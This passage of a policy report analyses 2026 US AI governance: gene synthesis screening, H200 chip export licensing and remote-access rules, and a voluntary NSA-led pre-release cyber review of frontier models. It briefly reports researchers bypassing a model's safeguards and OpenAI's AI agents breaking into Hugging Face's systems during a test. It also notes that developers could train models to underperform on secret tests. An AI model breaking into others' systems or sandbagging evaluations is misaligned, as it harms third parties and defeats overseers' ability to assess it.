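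The AI companies gave up little by signing, because DNA suppliers would do the work. The suppliers' support is better evidence that the rule is workable, since they would pay for it, although a universal rule would also protect them from cheaper competitors that skip the checks.

Congress has not yet passed a law on synthetic DNA screening, despite the idea's popularity. Mehta and Hopkins name congressional gridlock as one obstacle and warn that the industry could capture its regulator if it helps write its own rules.

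### The commitment and its delivery

An article in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, credited the Trump administration with accelerating the move from voluntary standards to requirements, and cited the May order's demand for enforcement. Judged by its text alone, the screening policy is arguably the administration's strongest commitment on AI safety, because it would penalize people who ignored it. CAISI's agreements let companies withdraw, and AI Forge funds research that nobody has to use.

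The claim is much weaker when judged by what has happened since January 2025. Had Trump left the 2024 framework alone, its second stage would have begun on 13 October 2026, with the 50-nucleotide threshold and a check for pieces that fit together. His administration instead took 15 months beyond its own deadline to produce a replacement, which takes full effect around October 2027. The replacement will rely on tests instead of suppliers' promises. That may prove worth the delay, because a rule that nobody checks can fail unnoticed, but laboratories have had to work without a settled rule in the meantime.

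The episode also supports a warning by Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to put the funding rule into law because "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken the incentive to invest in screening. A later president could rewrite the new policy as Trump rewrote Biden's. The new policy also calls for a review at least every four years.

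Carrying out the rule now depends mostly on NIST, which has to write the standards, verify the software and test the suppliers. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time for so much work. Esvelt also expected a heavy workload for universities' biosafety officers. The 340-day phase-in ends around 11 October 2027. If NIST has not verified any screening software by then, no supplier will be able to qualify, and the White House will have to postpone the rule or stop federally funded laboratories from buying synthetic DNA.

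## Chip export controls: what was kept and what was loosened

Chip controls, like the DNA rule, restrict something physical that a developer needs. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs, and since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the best ones to China. The second Trump administration kept that requirement, but in January 2026 it made licences for some powerful chips much easier to get. In November 2026 it tightened controls on Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries.

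### How BIS measures a chip

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, scores a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). A chip does more calculations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so its raw speed depends on the number format. Multiplying speed by the length of the numbers removes most of the difference:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

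Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same product. If the formats give different products, BIS uses the highest. BIS doesn't count the extra speed that chipmakers claim for data with many zeros.

Under thresholds that BIS set in 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Below that, BIS also considers performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because a buyer could otherwise get the same power from a larger number of small, dense chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay just outside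 these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

In January 2026 BIS added upper limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Chips below both can now get a licence for China more easily. Using the makers' published speeds, four chips compare as follows:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Against the 2026 limits |
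|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Below both |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,610 | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Just below both |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Above both |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The company's newest chips, the Rubin family, are faster still.

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip typically has to read the model's weights again for each token. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 50 times a second and the H200 at most 60. In a single conversation, this limits how fast the model can write, however quickly the chip calculates. When a chip serves many users at once, each read of the weights serves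 all of them, so processing speed matters more.

The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. The H20 was therefore much better at running models than its TPP suggested, and the 2023 thresholds did not account for this.

### From the H20 to the H200

The administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that, in return for licences, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China.

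Lawyers questioned the August revenue-sharing deal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars fees for licence applications. The deal also weakened the security argument for the restriction, since taking a share of the revenue did not reduce any danger the H20 had posed in Chinese hands in April. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few that autumn.

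In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have set chip limits for most of the world. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to write one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) faults the agency for discarding a working rule before it had another.

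On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. He excluded the Blackwell and Rubin chips. BIS implemented the announcement through a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, and a proclamation of 14 January imposed the fee.

The fee is collected as an import tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the January rule requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment before it goes to China. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where Trump's proclamation imposes a 25% import tariff on them. This amounts to an export fee, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS thought the testing requirement might also be a way around the constitutional ban on export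 taxes.

### The January rule, condition by condition

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that are below both limits and were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, provided the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Applications without the certifications still face a presumption of denial. So do sales to other countries under a US arms embargo, to Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau, and from one foreign country to another. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

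The exporter must show that its sales to China will not make American customers wait longer for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that the exports will not use factory capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These requirements resemble the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers priority, which Congress had left out of its annual defence bill a month earlier.

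A volume cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to US customers since the chip went on sale, measured by TPP. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have a cap of zero, so the company cannot use this route for another China-only design like the H20. The cap is otherwise an odd safeguard, because it depends on the chip's US sales rather than on how much computing power would be dangerous in China.

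The checks on buyers are the longest part. The exporter has to:

- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses, and that no blacklisted company will use them remotely;
- describe how the buyer screens its own customers and how it protects the chips physically;
- list any remote users that are based in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places;
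- verify, if the buyer rents out computing power, that the weights of models trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

An independent laboratory must then confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. Testing is a good safeguard against exporters mislabelling their chips, but it does not affect what happens to the chips after delivery.

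### A ceiling of almost 900,000 chips

CNAS estimated that the cap would let through 890,000 chips. It started from a calculation by Epoch AI, a research group, that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, by the end of 2025. CNAS took about two million of these to be H200s and added AMD's MI325X sales, equal to another 97,000 H200s in computing power. It then assumed that about 85% of the total, or 1.8 million, had gone to American users, and halved that number.

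CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the new imports could more than double that year's supply. It compared the total to nearly all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the US government also approved the older and slower chips that meet the limits, the ceiling would rise to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

The estimated American share comes from data on supercomputers in early 2025, and the Chinese figure averages two forecasts that differ widely. But an error in the American share would change the ceiling only moderately. If 75% of the chips had gone to American users, China could still buy nearly 800,000. A more serious limitation is that the ceiling is the number of chips the rule permits, not a prediction of how many China would buy or Beijing would let in.

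CNAS considered the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". Once chips are in China, a buyer can pass them to someone else, and front companies can hide who is buying. In 2024, researchers found that Huawei, which is under US sanctions, had probably used a company called Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chip components from TSMC. Remote use is even harder to police, because exporters depend on Chinese companies such as Alibaba to report on their customers, and Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services.

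CNAS was equally doubtful about the promise to protect American supply. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with the same manufacturing process, and its chief executive had said its advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. Suppliers had also sold all their high-bandwidth memory for 2026. With both in short supply, any chip made for China would probably displace another.

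Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs BIS, defended the H200 sales. He argued that controls should change with technology and that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had similarly argued that shutting American companies out helps their Chinese competitors. BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

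CNAS conceded part of this argument, accepting that the American lead will still widen if American computing power keeps growing about threefold a year while exports to China stay fixed. However, Kessler's defence does not address the doubts about enforcement, since export conditions have little effect if nobody can check them.

### What reached China

The dispute was largely theoretical in the first half of 2026. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Washington had licensed more buyers, and both governments were still watching the trade closely (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

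The main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese chips. In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under import licences granted case by case. Washington had allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

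Deliveries then grew. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She also said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

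The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia had sold all those chips in that quarter, they would have cost about $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price of an H200. Either Nvidia recorded many of the sales in other periods, some of the chips came by another route, or the count is too high. If the count is right, exporters had used about two-thirds of the CNAS ceiling within a year, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

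Officials' checks on buyers look weak on the evidence so far. Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and The New York Times later found dozens of approved buyers and handlers with questionable ties. One of them, New Matrix, was registered at an empty building near Beijing, and its owners had links to a private equity firm that Washington had restricted in 2024. Two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The empty building does not prove that the chips were diverted, since a buyer may keep them elsewhere. But the January rule requires a description of the buyer's physical security, and a visit to the address would have raised questions.

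Haste may have contributed. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Rushing would be a serious fault under a case-by-case policy, because the main safeguard is officials' judgement of each buyer.

### Smuggling and the Action Plan's enforcement items

Export controls also fail when people smuggle chips. On the day Trump announced that he would license H200 sales to China, federal prosecutors disclosed that they had broken up a network that illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips there.

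The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had treated access to computing power as a matter of national security and asked for stricter enforcement. Its main items on chips were:

- *Location checks*: the Commerce Department and White House offices should explore using features in the chips themselves to confirm that they are not in countries of concern.
- *Monitoring abroad*: the Commerce Department should work with intelligence agencies on enforcement and watch where chips end up, especially in countries where BIS has no officer.
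- *Chipmaking equipment*: BIS should develop controls on the components of machines that make chips, because existing controls cover mostly whole systems.
- *Allies*: the United States should press partner countries to adopt similar controls and not to sell China what American companies may not.

In January 2026, CNAS recommended location checks as a partial remedy for chip diversion, and noted that Nvidia had reportedly built technology that begins to make them possible. But BIS did not require the checks in its January rule, which relies on paperwork from the buyer, so they have been announced but not carried out. The plan also called for selling American AI systems to allies. The January rule conflicts with that goal in one respect, because it protects supply for American customers but not for those in allied countries.

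### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one remotely. From the early 2020s, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought so many advanced chips that these countries regularly ranked among the ten largest importers, and companies based in China rented time on those chips over the internet. BIS had told the industry that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

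BIS closed much of this gap in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will give companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several sites. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

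Data-centre operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If a data-centre operator will not tell an exporter enough about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the duty extends to customers' customers, because a European start-up that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company also counts.

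The rule contains other changes:

- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a design from an unvetted company is harmless, which should make another case like Sophgo less likely.
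- The Diffusion Rule formally disappears, along with its control on the weights of advanced closed models.

BIS never enforced the control on model weights, so removing it changes little in practice. But the export rules no longer have a specific category for finished models, even though the chip controls are supposed to keep China from building them.

The rule may not fully survive a legal challenge. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of it, because BIS had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote use, the Remote Access Security Act, and Congress has not passed it. BIS also argues that part of the practice was already illegal, because a 2023 rule barred chip exports to any data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power.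 It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Many of them had relied on BIS's earlier advice, so a court may be sceptical of its reading of that rule.

The limit is fairly low. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule would have allowed shipments more than twice that size without a licence, though it counted them differently. So on remote use, the Trump administration ended up stricter than the rule it had dropped as too burdensome. But applications are reviewed case by case, so the effect depends on the same officials whose approvals of H200 buyers have drawn criticism.

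### The position in late 2026

BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale saw this as a sign of a split in the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report relayed in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

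Huang left Nvidia in mid-November after reports of a relationship with a woman whom the US government was investigating for possibly helping China's intelligence service and chip smugglers. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the affair. BIS cannot have drafted so long a rule in a few days, but the scandal may also explain its timing.

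China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, without settling the dispute over chips. That week Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). On that reasoning, the chip performance that the US allows for export should keep rising as chips improve, even though the risks of a model trained on a given amount of computing power stay the same.

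Congress has mostly tried to make the controls stricter. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a week after the January rule, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversaries through a review much like the one for arms sales. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends.

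By December 2026, the chip controls fit more than one of the five labels because BIS has kept the licence requirement, weakened it for the H200 and similar chips, and added a control on remote use. Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments, so the weakening has less effect for now, but the January rule is still in force and a new chief executive could resume the sales.

### Whether chip controls make AI safer

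BIS defends the November rule on AI safety grounds, warning that large amounts of computing power can train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or run cyberattacks. Chips are also one of the few ingredients of AI that a government can count, so controlling them is a practical way to limit who builds the most capable systems. In CAISI's tests, several open-weight Chinese models answered dangerous requests that American products refuse, which adds to the case for controls. Nobody can recall such a model once it is public, so delaying it may be the only way to limit the harm.

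Critics argue that these controls do not change AI itself. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford and release a model without passing any test. Supporters answer that a longer lead gives American companies time to work on safety without fear of being overtaken. But no rule requires companies to use the time that way, and officials who describe AI as a race to be won have usually treated a lead as a reason to go faster. Controls may also make it harder for Washington and Beijing to cooperate on accidents, though both have an interest in doing so.

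Another disagreement is over whether American sales would slow China's own chip industry. Huang's argument implies that they would, by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But in 2026 Beijing restricted imports of a chip that its companies wanted, because it had decided to build its own supply whatever Washington sold. If the Chinese industry grows at much the same pace either way, American sales mainly add to China's total chip supply, as CNAS argued. Even a complete ban would leave China with its own chips and smuggled ones, so controls can only delay Chinese developers.

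The safety benefit of the delay depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. A Chinese company that stays just under the November limit can rent 12 million TPP, which at 16 bits per operation is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Even at full speed, which no real system reaches, the company would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which Biden's order required developers to report a general-purpose model. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to training a frontier model, unless the company rents from many unconnected data centres.

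These rules hardly hinder the training of a biological model. The same rented chips would reach 10^23 operations, Biden's lower threshold for biological models, in about 37 hours, and could match the computing used to train Evo 2, the largest such model of early 2025, in five weeks. Chip controls can delay a Chinese rival to the best American chatbots, but specialised models that might help an expert design a worse pathogen need far less computing power than the rules restrict.

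## Government access to powerful models before release

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told security agencies to set up a voluntary review of American companies' models before release. The review covers only models that are unusually good at hacking. CAISI already tested unreleased models under its own agreements, but the order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in the new review.

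### Mythos and the drafting of the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build attacks on them by itself. The announcement began the process that led to the order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. By the second week of June Anthropic had two successors, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

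A criminal could use such a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and break into its network, and the company that wrote the software could use it to find and fix the same flaw. Repairs take time, so the danger depends partly on whether attackers or defenders get the model first.

In early May the White House was reportedly considering pre-clearance, under which a company would need the government's approval before a release. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) advised officials to select developers for review rather than individual models, but the order covers models. The group argued that a frontier system's abilities now come from the model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. A list of models could therefore miss a dangerous system built from a harmless-looking model.

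Trump called off the signing of a first version of the order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, while the order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

### The procedure, step by step

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump opens it by praising his removal of Biden's constraints on AI developers, then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". One section, on defending government computers and critical infrastructure, includes a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies would share the software flaws they find and coordinate repairs.

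Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, 60 days to design the review of frontier models. The steps are:

1. *Benchmark.* The agencies build a classified set of tests to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. *Threshold.* The NSA director determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Defense Department.
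3. *Designation.* A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
4. *Access.* If it does, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
5. *Partners.* The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

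The text is somewhat unclear about who makes the designation, because the sentence naming the NSA director could refer only to setting the threshold. The usual reading, which Mingyan Liu adopts in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the sentence covers both decisions.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not the public launch. The order sets no interval between the two and doesn't specify what happens if the agencies find a serious danger or need more time.

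Trump ruled out using section 3 to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, an online legal forum, argued that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, so the government kept its other powers over AI companies, including export controls.

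NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a minor role. The three lead agencies must consult it, through the commerce secretary, on the design of the review, but the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA director consults on the threshold. CAISI's testers may therefore have little say in what counts as dangerous.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither the review nor the clearinghouse came with new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in 2027.

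### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the agencies had finished the framework. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, BIS ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

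The BIS order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks they were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had used export controls as a last resort, "after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not disclose a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decision was based on concerns about the model and how much on the administration's existing feud with Anthropic.

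Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated in private, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

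The government made a request to OpenAI instead of issuing an order. The company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, having told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE, OpenAI did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a broad launch.

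### A framework few people have read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

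That month the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The large developers therefore know more about the review's terms than small competitors, which may not know whether their next models would qualify.

On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked Trump to publish the framework. The coalition had 28 members, from both left and right (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal agencies for the unclassified parts and the names of participants, and sought a court order by 30 September. A White House spokesperson said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going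 to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for the text on 6 October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and it remained unpublished a week later (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). There is no public sign that the White House has released it since.

Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part or what the reviewers found. The best evidence that anyone has used the review comes from Altman, who said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". Little is known about other models:

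| Model | What the government is known to have done | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control order of 12 June | Both offline for up to 19 days or more; Mythos 5 then limited to approved US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited launch, 26 June | About two weeks with selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Review, according to Altman | No delay or change publicly attributed to it |
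| Mythos 5.1 | Request to hold new models back from British testers | Available at first only to a group of US organisations |

The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners at home and abroad, which sounds like the joint selection of trusted partners described in the order. The British institute's director acknowledged that the institute did not have the Anthropic model but said it had tested Astra before release.

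Asking the British institute to wait weakens safety testing. The institute is far better funded than CAISI and is one of the best-equipped testers, but waiting keeps it from testing models when developers can most easily fix problems.

No developer has publicly described changing a model because of the review, but only OpenAI is known to have said that it took part.

### Voluntary review or licensing

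Critics on the left and right argue that the government has in effect created a licensing system. The Center for American Progress bases its case on the fact that OpenAI accepted a request it openly disliked two weeks after officials punished Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the testing programme an involuntary preapproval regime even before GPT-5.6's broad launch. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* criticises the White House for shaping the industry case by case without clear rules.

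The comparison with licensing is partly right. A licensing law would forbid a company to release a model without permission, and Executive Order 14409 does not. OpenAI could legally have refused the request over GPT-5.6. But a company considering refusal in late June knew that the government had just shut down a competitor's main product at short notice. OpenAI's statements suggest that it would not have chosen the limited launch itself. They do not prove that it agreed out of fear of an export control order, since a company that sells to the government has other motives to cooperate.

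Critics on the right worry mainly about delays. RANE warned that limits on public release and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell rival models. The Center for American Progress is more concerned about abuse of power, and points out that without public rules officials could give early access to one political party and deny it to the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, though the lack of public rules would also make it hard to discover.

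### Objections to the design

Liu mainly objects that the NSA both writes the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the standards while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure sites and do not depend on AI developers for money. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

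The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had access under the informal process by August, and calls the list an industrial policy without accountability. Early access to a strong hacking model helps a bank find its weak points before criminals do, but also gives it an advantage over smaller banks not on the list. The order mentions rural hospitals and community banks only as possible recipients of cyber tools, in the section on defending infrastructure. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

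Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that gave a novice reliable help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements cover biological and chemical risks, but the order does not give partners a head start in preparing for them.

The timing of access is also a weakness. The order arranges access before a developer shares a model with partners, but developers use new models internally before then. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A pre-release review can help address the risk of customers misusing a product, but it may come too late to prevent accidents inside the company. The order lets developers approach the government during a model's development, but sets no earlier point at which they should.

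De Mooy accepts that some pre-release review is reasonable but objects that developers cannot predict when it applies. Biden's computing threshold was public, so a company could calculate before training whether its model would exceed it. But a developer can greatly improve a model after its main training with relatively little extra computing, and better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Testing what a model can do avoids both problems, but it requires a working version. De Mooy suggests using a public measure as a first screen and keeping the detailed tests classified.

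De Mooy also wants a fixed deadline for each review, release by default unless the government invokes a specific legal power, and a right to appeal. The Atlantic Council's article proposes related limits on emergency orders like the one against Fable 5. Before shutting down a widely used model, officials would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. CAISI would make the findings, and BIS could act only on them. The article acknowledges that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to a shutdown.

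### Reasons for secrecy and for voluntary participation

The White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because tests related to national security may contain classified information. Secrecy also makes practical sense because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to do badly on them, or stop improving it just below the threshold.

But these reasons for secrecy apply more to the tests than to the rest of the framework. De Mooy points out that for decades the government published the encryption key length at which export rules applied while keeping its own code-breaking methods classified. It could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the rules for choosing partners and the number of models examined each year.

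Voluntary participation let the agencies produce a framework in two months, while a law would have taken much longer. A president who tried to compel companies without a statute would probably have lost in court, as Just Security argued. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the government could block a company's revenue, an administration could demand concessions unrelated to safety, including on what a model may discuss.

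The warning is reasonable, but it also applies to the present arrangement. The administration obtained commitments from Anthropic in June without a licensing law, and a statute could at least have limited the administration's requests. The Congressional Research Service identified another weakness of voluntary review, which is that a major developer can decline to take part. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights have even less reason to offer them to the NSA first.

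In September the White House chose an even lighter approach, an accord with six companies that relies on corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The June order remains in force.

### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would replace the invitation with a duty. Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and the two introduced it on 10 November. He has argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to take the government's place. Its main differences from the order, based on MeriTalk's account of the bill, are these:

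| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Rules | Framework not published | Commerce Department regulations |
| Risks | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| What developers provide | Access to the model | Access, plus information on training, safety tests and release plans |
| Time | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 |
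| After changes to a model | Not specified | New review if the changes are substantial |
| A bad result | No stated consequence | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| Missed deadline | Not specified | The developer may release the model |

The bill would address several objections to the order. It covers weapons that the order leaves out, and because agencies normally publish their regulations, a developer would have a better chance of knowing in advance whether its model is covered. The rule on missed deadlines would protect companies from endless reviews.

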